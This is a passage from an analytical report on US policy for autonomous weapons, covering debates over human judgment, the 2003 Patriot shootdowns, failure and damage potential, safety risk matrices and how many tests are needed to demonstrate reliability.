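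The fifth and sixth principles are the contentious ones. Once a person has started the attack sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within limits on time, area and targets. Work considers the standard of appropriate judgment met if the weapon's choice of target follows from a person's considered decision to launch a lawful attack. Having a person in or on the loop is optional and depends on the circumstances.

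Work defends this with the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It releases 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle on its own. The skeets strike within seconds, so having a person approve each strike would take 40 operators for one bomb. The example shows that approving every shot is impractical for some weapons. But a person has already chosen the group of vehicles, which is why the directive treats the bomb as semi-autonomous. The example is weak evidence about a weapon that searches for an hour, because one operator might have time to check what it has found.

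He also gives an example closer to the dispute, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the Pentagon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. The tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link to an operator could have helped, but it would have added cost, and the enemy could have attacked it.

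Work presents this as evidence of the Pentagon's caution, and it is, but it also shows how little his sixth principle would rule out. A commander who understood the weapon and decided to destroy the launchers in that box would have met the standard by making a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. The weapon stayed out of service because officials judged it too risky, and other officials could judge differently.

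He also argues against compulsory supervision on grounds of accuracy, warning that it could push commanders toward unguided weapons, which do more harm to bystanders. He cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets, and most of those errors to human operators. These findings show that human judgment, which both standards seek to protect, has often failed, but not that machines would do better, since people presumably made most of the identifications too.

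Later military writers have kept looking for firmer rules. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), an Army War College monograph, bases its principles on certification, authority, restriction and accountability.

### The dispute over a minimum

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object that the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment. It does not explain what an "appropriate level" is or who decides. A programme office, a commander and a senior reviewer could each choose a different amount of human involvement, and an outsider would have no standard for calling any of them wrong.

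They also criticise the 2023 version for dropping the word "control" in several places. They prefer it to "judgment" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was for "technical accuracy", because people had asked how control differed from judgment. One deletion that Human Rights Watch quotes is weak evidence of a retreat from human control. The old phrase, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", referred to hijacking, and the new text still requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties. The broader complaint is still valid, because a weapon could satisfy a rule about judgment at launch even if nobody could stop it afterwards.

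Human Rights Watch and the clinic want a treaty, or national laws, with three parts:

- a ban on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

By one count in 2023, more than 70 countries supported a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's defenders reply that it already has rules. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* cites the Pentagon's directive as proof that the principles and limits the UN General Assembly called for already exist. But those rules bind only the Pentagon, which can change them on its own.

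A better reply is that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. Horowitz and Scharre wanted any definition to be flexible enough to cover fighting inside a room in a city, a dogfight and a missile raid on a ship, and Work calls human supervision "contextually determined". This is a good argument against a single rule for every weapon, such as human approval of each shot, but not against having any minimum, because a standard that varies with the situation can still be broken.

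Both sides accept that people must decide to use force and remain responsible for it. They disagree about whether a decision to launch a weapon counts as judgment over every attack the weapon then makes. Robert Work accepts that it does, so long as the weapon stays within its authorised limits. Human Rights Watch and the clinic deny this for weapons that choose their targets without meaningful human control. Their proposed ban on targeting people also depends on the moral claim that some attacks would be wrong even if the weapon obeyed the law of war. Horowitz and Scharre called this sort of view "maximalist" and asked what problem would remain if a weapon could comply with every existing rule.

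Each side is partly right about the disputed premise. A commander's decision can reasonably cover a foreseeable attack, even if the exact target is unknown, but attacks become harder to foresee as the search grows wider and longer. *Taming Killer Robots*, an Air University paper by Cook, proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment, which would at least give reviewers something to assess. The directive's limits on time and area depend on the commander's intentions, so they could allow a day-long search of a whole province if the commander intended it. The Pentagon could instead cap the area and duration for each class of weapon and require a person to renew the decision to go beyond those limits. Reviewers could check these caps, which could differ between a ship's defences and a loitering drone. "Meaningful human control" would need similar figures before anyone could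 enforce it.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by NDTV that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to strike. The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so Bloomberg's account is the main public evidence of its contents.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the earlier debate called human on the loop. It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", with humans out of the loop.

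The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and states that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. It acknowledges that AI in targeting raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide any.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This description of current practice does not necessarily contradict the chapter, which is about the future. But the official did not define "critical operational decisions". Aegis and Patriot can select and engage targets in their automatic modes, so the claim about AI holds only if those systems do not count as AI. The directive also does not require a person in the loop,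 so the Pentagon could end the practice the official described without breaking its own policy.

The same question came up in the UN talks that September. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of a provision that would have required a person to verify a target identified by AI before a strike. They also got the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from the requirements for how systems operate. Washington may have objected to the verification rule because a ship's crew cannot check every incoming missile, but an exception for missile defences would have met that concern. Removing the whole provision leaves the United States free to drop human verification for other weapons too.

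## How autonomous weapons fail and how much damage a failure does

However carefully a commander decides to launch a weapon, the result depends on the weapon behaving as expected. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, examined what follows when it doesn't. He left law and ethics aside and assumed a weapon that works properly, and lawfully, under most conditions. He then compared weapons that pick their own targets with similar weapons that wait for a person's approval. His argument has five steps:

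1. People control an autonomous system only if they can predict what it will do and correct it when it does something else.
2. Complex systems sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted. Testing makes this rarer but cannot rule it out.
3. The harm from a failure depends on how much the system can do before a person corrects it.
4. A weapon that picks its own targets can do more harm in that time than a similar weapon that waits for approval.
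5. Copies of a weapon run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them.

Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons are riskier than their semi-autonomous equivalents even if they fail less often than people do, because their rare failures could be much larger. He wants militaries to keep a person in the loop wherever time and communications allow.

### Why complex weapons fail

Programming errors are the simplest cause of failure. Scharre cites estimates that commercial software averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Most would never matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones would cause a failure.

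Other failures come from conditions that the designers didn't consider. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Nobody had tested how the software would handle the date line, even though it was well known.

Operators can also misunderstand a machine that is doing what its designers intended. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misread its behaviour and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board.

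In war, an enemy will look for failures and try to cause them. Scharre lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false data) and exploiting predictable behaviour. An enemy who knew that a Harpy drone dives at certain radar signals could place a transmitter beside a hospital.

Learning systems also make mistakes that people find hard to anticipate. Scharre describes experiments by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune in which image classifiers labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The classifiers were otherwise about as accurate as people, but no person would have made these errors, so people had little basis for guessing where the next one would occur.

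Such systems may behave well in almost every situation, and Scharre does not call them unpredictable, but their users don't know exactly which situations will make them fail. An operator who knows that a weapon fails in snow can keep it out of snow.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure sets off the next before people can step in.

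His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Backup pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and the light for that valve failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

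Each fault was small and preventable. The accident came from their combination, which no one had listed for testing. Scharre infers that weapons, too, are certain to have some failures if they are used for long enough.

Other researchers, including Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, study "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. People in these organisations are highly trained, expect failure and learn from near misses. Scharre's best military example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began. By 2003 it had lost one more, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarine engineering also improved over the century, so the programme is probably not the only reason losses fell.

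Scharre doubts that militaries could copy the US submarine force's approach to safety for autonomous weapons. Submariners are a small, specialised community, and other parts of the US military do not work as they do. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He also points to mistakes with nuclear weapons, which militaries have every reason to handle carefully. In 1980 a faulty computer chip led US commanders to report 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles, and in 2007 a bomber crew flew six nuclear weapons between two American bases without knowing it. Yet no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, which gives some support to the view that militaries can handle dangerous weapons safely.

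The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Perrow claims that the accident rate cannot reach zero, and the submariners showed that it can fall a long way. The phrase "inevitable over a long enough period" describes both a weapon that kills a friendly crew once in 50 years and one that does so every week. Perrow's theory is therefore a good reason to plan for failure but gives little reason to reject any particular weapon. Perrow recommended comparing a system's potential for catastrophe with the cost of the alternatives.

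That comparison needs a failure rate, which organisations are bad at estimating. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later. Managers can believe a failure rate is low without having run enough tests to establish it.

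### Damage before anyone can step in

Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do when it fails, before a person corrects it. This depends on the warhead, the type of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long someone takes to notice and respond. He compares four radar-hunting weapons, two of them hypothetical, that could all use the same sensor and targeting software.

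| Weapon | Who approves the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One per launch |
| Harpy | Nobody | Over 2.5 hours | One per munition, though operators may be unable to recall those already flying |
| Drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | A person, for each target | Many hours | One, after which the person can refuse the rest |
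| Drone that doesn't ask (hypothetical) | Nobody | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The same software error could cause all four weapons to mistake a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar, but the consequences would differ greatly, and testing the sensor alone would not show that difference.

A Harpy destroys itself in its first attack, so it can never hit more than one wrong target. A drone that attacks without human approval is more dangerous mainly because it carries more ammunition and can be reused. A military could also send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but an armed patrol drone might in effect start a war without a human decision.

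Scharre says that autonomous weapons inherently have higher damage potential, but this holds only when other features are equal. A bomber that drops a large bomb on the wrong building, with a person's approval, does more damage than a misguided Harpy.

### One flaw in 100 munitions

Suppose a military has 100 identical munitions, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. On average, one will fail, whether the failures are independent, as when each munition has its own chance of a cracked part, or come from a flaw in the software they all run. If the shared flaw appears only under a condition that occurs 1 per cent of the time, such as an unfamiliar type of jamming, all 100 will fail together when that condition occurs.

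| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero (1 in 10²⁰⁰) | 1% |

Of the two, only the shared flaw could plausibly destroy 100 wrong targets in an afternoon, yet it looks safer on most days because nothing goes wrong 99 times in 100. A military that judged the weapon by its average performance, or by a long run of uneventful use, could not tell the two apart.

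The F-22s are a real case of a shared flaw, since all eight had the same software error and met its trigger at the same time. Causes other than software can also make many systems fail at once. In 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

Real fleets would usually fall between the two columns. If the commander spread the munitions over ten areas and jamming occurred independently in each, one munition would still fail on average. The chance of any failure would be about 10 per cent, but a failure would normally involve only ten munitions. Dispersal would not help if the trigger were a date or an enemy's hack that reached every munition.

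Watching the early results helps much more against a shared flaw. If the commander launches one munition, sees it hit the wrong target and holds back the other 99, the flaw causes one wrong attack instead of 100. The average number of wrong attacks falls from 1 to 0.01. When failures are independent, the commander learns nothing about the remaining munitions from the first result. Pausing only works if the commander learns the result before the next launch. A HARM crew knows within minutes, but a Harpy might search for hours while the commander launches the rest.

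Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to the circuit breakers that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. He adds that people differ, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. He is right about errors as specific as a software bug, but armies train soldiers to react alike, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned the same habit.

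### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. CNAS covers these cases in Scharre's report and in Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). The two are not independent, since Hawley commented on a draft of Scharre's report and Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's paper. Readers can check both against official inquiries.

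The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot's software identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

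The British board found a long list of contributing faults:

- Engineers had based the software's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the criteria were too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used.
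- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.
- The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The board calls the battery's operation "autonomous" because it worked without its own links to headquarters, not because the Patriot fired by itself. FlightGlobal blurred this distinction when it reported that operating in "autonomous mode" caused the misidentification.

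The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any shot. On 2 April a Patriot falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order allowed them to fire, and one did. The interceptor found no missile and locked on to a nearby F/A-18. UPI (2003) reported that the F/A-18's pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White, had written in his last email home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns.

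According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, US Central Command's investigation found that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. That would mean people deliberately fired because of false information, whereas in Hawley's account nobody chose to fire. A clearer display of the operating mode might have prevented the accident Hawley describes but not the one Central Command does. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he thought unfair, while Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

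The people at the controls did not stop the wrong shot in either shootdown. Commanders limited the harm afterwards by ordering the launchers to standby and then, after the F/A-18 was shot down, by letting Patriots fire only with the Air Force's specific permission. Scharre argues that this human intervention kept two accidents from becoming mass fratricide, and that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft. This is plausible, since the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar.

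But the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than his. It shows the value of being able to switch a weapon off after its first mistake, which a supervised autonomous weapon also allows. It is weak evidence that a person who approves every shot will catch the mistake beforehand, since nobody caught it in time to save the Tornado.

### Training and trust

Hawley had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s and warned the Army about its automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He traces the trouble to the mode's logic, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything incoming was hostile. Patriot worked at lower altitudes among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode. After the mode appeared to succeed against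 Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it while reducing its crews' training and experience.

Hawley concludes that people are very poor at supervising automation. They can't stay alert through long uneventful periods, and they lose the skills and the overview of the situation they would need to take over. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More automation tends to require more training, because operators have to understand the system well enough to know when it is wrong. Hawley argues that a supervised weapon is in practice fully automatic if its crew is poorly trained.

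He recommends that crews build trust gradually, by learning from experience when the system errs, and that training use hard cases instead of rote drills. He also recommends that developers test how people and automation work together while the design can still be changed, which the Pentagon's usual sequence of fixed requirements, development and late testing makes difficult.

Other evidence supports Hawley, who had an interest in showing that his 1992 warning was right. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers' skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied" because their training focused on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", that operators had learned to trust the software, and that crews needed more control. It also found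 that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly in exercises long before the war, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

The Army added oversight of firing decisions, and it now trains crews on situations like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the system. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, that crews still moved on before they became expert, and that similar errors appeared in operational tests when events departed from the script.

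Ding (2024) argues instead that the Patriot's malfunction came from a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. He also finds software decisions behind other accidents, including the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, by the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), likewise calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems".

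The Tornado case fits both explanations. The overly broad missile criteria were a design decision, as Ding would expect, but training had made the crew quick to fire, and a crew trained to wait would probably not have fired. Hawley's third recommendation is close to Ding's view, because both call for involving users while engineers can still change the software.

### Limits on time and area

The 2012 version of the directive required a weapon to stay within the commander's time limits, or else break off or ask an operator. The 2023 version extended this rule to geographic area and other operational constraints.

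This rule reduces the damage from a weapon that searches for targets. A limit of 20 minutes would shorten a Harpy's search path from 500 kilometres to about 62. If objects it might mistake for enemy radars were spread evenly along the path, it would be about one-eighth as likely to meet one. A small search area also lets a commander check beforehand what is inside it.

The rule does less to limit other parts of damage potential. It does not cap the number of attacks inside the area, so a drone with six missiles could fire all of them at wrong targets within minutes and still comply. It also does not cap how many identical munitions a commander may launch at once. The rule relies on the weapon's own clock and navigation, which would probably keep working if target recognition failed. But an enemy could use false position signals to lead the weapon outside the boundary without it breaking off.

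The rule would not have saved either aircraft in 2003. A Patriot battery stays in one place and completes an engagement quickly, so both shots were well within any sensible limit on time and area. For defensive weapons like this, a cap on the number of engagements before a person must renew permission would help more, though too low a cap would leave the battery unable to defend against a large attack.

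Physical access is another protection. Scharre notes that crews of today's supervised defences, on bases or on ships such as those with Aegis, can disable the weapon by hand if the software stops responding to commands. A remote supervisor can intervene only through the software, and a hack or fault that makes the weapon attack wrongly might also block the command to stop.

### Human error and the cost of delay

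One objection to requiring human control is that people make terrible mistakes too, so if a machine makes fewer, the requirement could lead to more deaths. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a critical study of air-defence systems, examines the shooting down of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, as well as the Patriot cases.

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a person. His argument therefore depends on the same losses being worse when they happen all at once than when they are spread out. This is often true in military terms. An air force can absorb the loss of 100 aircraft more easily over a long war than in one day, and a burst of wrong attacks during a crisis could start a war. For the victims, however, it makes no difference whether the other deaths happened on the same day. His case for a person in the loop is much stronger as an argument about military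 catastrophe and escalation than about the total number of civilians killed.

People sometimes catch errors that a machine would miss. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would not consist of five and correctly reported a malfunction. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American crew steering a weapon toward a suspected radar saw the outline of a church and diverted the weapon into a field three seconds before impact. Both decisions depended on knowledge outside the targeting task. But these are selected successes, so they don't show how often people catch such errors.

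Delay can be dangerous too. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes government auditors who blamed a software problem in the weapons control computer. Operator hesitation did not cause those deaths, but they show how much harm a missed interception can do. Hawley says the Air Force's restrictions after the second shootdown in 2003 practically took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to request permission to fire. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

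Both Hawley and Scharre accept that defences need a high degree of automation when many missiles arrive together. When there is time, Scharre prefers the approach used by C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortars. C-RAM automatically tracks friendly aircraft and marks zones around them where it won't fire. A person still confirms each target, which helps only if they have the time and a reason to reject one.

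How much delay is worthwhile depends largely on the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during some 41,000 coalition flights in 2003. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for one, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft. Against 100 missiles with 100 friendly aircraft in the sky, the same software would almost never raise a false alarm, and waiting would mostly lead to more deaths.

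How much a crew should trust a weapon depends on the conditions in which they use it. The Patriot's automatic mode suited the saturation attack its designers feared, but in the 2003 invasion of Iraq the Army used it when friendly flights greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. Commanders could have estimated that ratio before the invasion and required a second check for as long as it stayed high.

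## How much testing reliability requires

Any estimate of false alarms depends on how often the software errs, and militaries learn that mostly from tests. Directive 3000.09 requires tests for every weapon it covers but does not state how many tests are enough or how reliable a weapon must be.

### "Sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels"

As Scharre points out, the 2023 change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" softened the testing requirement. But the old wording required a certainty that no test can provide, since a weapon that succeeds a thousand times may still fail on the next attempt. The word "ensure" also still appears in the 2023 directive's section on testing, so an official who wanted to hold a programme to the older standard would have some text to cite.

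The directive's glossary defines failure broadly, as a loss of function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado in 2003 therefore failed by this definition, even though its software applied the criteria engineers had given it.

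In 2023 the drafters added a sentence explaining what it means to minimise failure. Programmes must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but need not reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Some clarification like this was necessary, because an air-defence battery that never fired would never hit the wrong target but would also fail to protect anyone.

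"Sufficient" and "acceptable" have no numerical definition. For weapons that need senior review, the directive bases the standard of testing on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A drone with six missiles should therefore need more evidence than a Harpy, which can attack only once, but the reviewers decide how much more.

### The risk matrix in Standard 882E

For system safety, the directive refers programmes to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for managing the risk of accidents. Under the standard, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one for severity and probability. A matrix then converts the two ratings into a level of risk. The table also gives the example probabilities from the standard's appendix, which are non-mandatory guidance.

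| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

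A catastrophic accident is one that could kill someone or cause at least $10 million of damage. A critical accident could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. The other two categories cover lost working days and smaller harms.

The catastrophic category has no upper limit. It includes an attack on one lorry driver and an attack on a full airliner, as well as a single mistake by a Harpy and six mistakes by a drone. The matrix therefore misses much of what Scharre called damage potential.

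The rating also depends on whether engineers measure probability per missile firing, per flight hour, per year of service or over the life of one item, all of which the standard allows. A missile with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error per firing is rated "remote". If a military fires 5,000 of them, the chance of at least one such error is nearly 40 per cent. However, the standard describes each level for a whole fleet as well as for a single item, and it requires programmes to document their numerical definitions.

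It defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Acceptability therefore depends on that authority's decision. The decision is subject to a real check, since a representative of the weapon's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. But the definition gives no standard for deciding which risks to accept, so it adds little to the directive's "acceptable levels".

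The standard is more demanding about remedies. Engineers should first try to design a hazard out, then reduce it by changing the design or adding safety devices, then add warnings, and only then turn to procedures and training. For hazards that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army adopted closer oversight and better crew training, both of which fall under procedures and training.

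The standard has changed little since 2012. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 amendment that added civilian harm. The Pentagon wanted safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. According to DeLuca, a Pentagon working group could revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a commercial one. The standard was still in use in May 2026, when the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued rules for its Arnold test complex under which risks the standard rates as Serious count as High.

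The Department of Defense says in the standard that the probability of a software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and that engineers cannot estimate it as they do for hardware. They instead rate software by the severity of a possible accident and by how much control the software has. The top control category covers software that can cause an accident before anything else can detect the problem and intervene. If such software could kill, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. A programme that skips this work must record the risk as High.

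This approach specifies how much work to do but not what the work has to find. It is reasonable for software that people wrote, because an analyst can find a faulty rule by reading the code. A learning system has no such rule to find, so assessing its reliability depends more on testing.

### Counting the trials

The simplest test of a weapon's reliability is to run it many times and require it to succeed every time. The number of trials needed follows from a short argument.

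1. If the weapon's true reliability is R and the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all n trials is Rⁿ.
2. Testers who want confidence C run enough trials to make that chance no greater than 1 − C. A weapon with reliability R or worse would then rarely pass by luck.
3. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up to a whole trial.

To demonstrate 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, a weapon must complete 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.1. Demonstrating 99.9 per cent reliability at the same confidence takes 2,995 such trials, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) is 2,994.2.

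| Reliability to show | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.9999% | about 2.3 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising confidence from 90 to 99 per cent only doubles the number of trials needed, but demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many. At five trials a week, 299 trials would take a little over a year and 2,995 would take more than 11 years.

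A result at 95 per cent confidence means that a weapon with exactly the target reliability would have passed the test no more than one time in 20, and a less reliable one would have passed even less often. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance the weapon is reliable enough.

Good weapons can also fail this test. A weapon that is truly 99.9 per cent reliable has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim. If engineers change the software in response to the failure, the later trials test a slightly different weapon from the earlier ones.

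To move a potentially fatal hazard from High to Serious risk in the matrix, a programme has to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure at 95 per cent confidence. Moving it to Medium requires a rate below 1 in a million, which takes about three million such trials.

Hardware engineers can show that a system fails as rarely as once in a million times without running millions of trials. If a bomb has two safety locks that fail independently, and each fails once in 1,000 times, both will fail together once in a million times. Checking each lock's failure rate takes only 2,995 trials. Two pieces of software that share training data or a sensor may well fail together, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

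The kind of trial matters as much as the number. If a radar-hunting drone flies 299 times against enemy radars and hits every one, the tests show that it finds its targets, but not whether it would attack a civilian transmitter. To test for unintended engagements, testers need trials in which the system should hold fire.

Showing that a failure is rare can take a very large number of trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that Patriot software would misidentify no more than one friendly flight in 41,000, roughly the number of coalition flights in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, testers would need about 123,000 trials without a misidentification. No army could fly that many test flights, but it could replay recorded radar tracks of friendly aircraft through the software.

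### When the trials do not resemble use

The formula assumes that each trial is a random draw from the missions the weapon will fly and that the system behaves the same in a test as in use. The second assumption is safe for a radar seeker but less so for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Suppose a weapon is 99 per cent reliable in the conditions its testers tried, and nine-tenths of its missions take place in those conditions. In the other tenth, perhaps in heavy smoke, it is only 60 per cent reliable. Its overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 95.1 per cent. It will fail in 4.9 per cent of missions, about five times the rate found in testing.

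After 2,995 trials of the same kind, the testers would have a more precise figure for clear air but would know no more about smoke. If they had instead spread 299 trials across conditions in the same proportions as real missions, about 30 would have taken place in smoke, and they could have expected about 15 failures in all. Even ten trials in smoke would almost certainly have exposed the problem, because a weapon that is 60 per cent reliable has only a 0.6 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

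Finding a weakness therefore takes little effort once somebody thinks to look for it. But eight factors, such as weather, terrain and type of target, with five settings each, produce 390,625 combinations.

Engineers testing a conventional missile can use physics to predict how it will perform in conditions they haven't tested. If it flies well at −10°C and at 30°C, they can usually infer that it will fly well at 10°C. The Pentagon's developmental testing office argues in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that this kind of inference makes it feasible to test a complex system comprehensively. It adds that machine learning has no underlying theory to support the inference, and that learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in input.

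Learning systems handle many new inputs well. A classifier that scores 99 per cent on a random sample of images it has never seen will probably score about the same on other images from the same source. The formula covers that case, but it stops applying under distribution shift, when the images in use come from a different source, as is likely in a war. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), their committee expected every deployed model to meet conditions missing from its training data and to behave in unanticipated ways.

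### Why learning systems are harder to test

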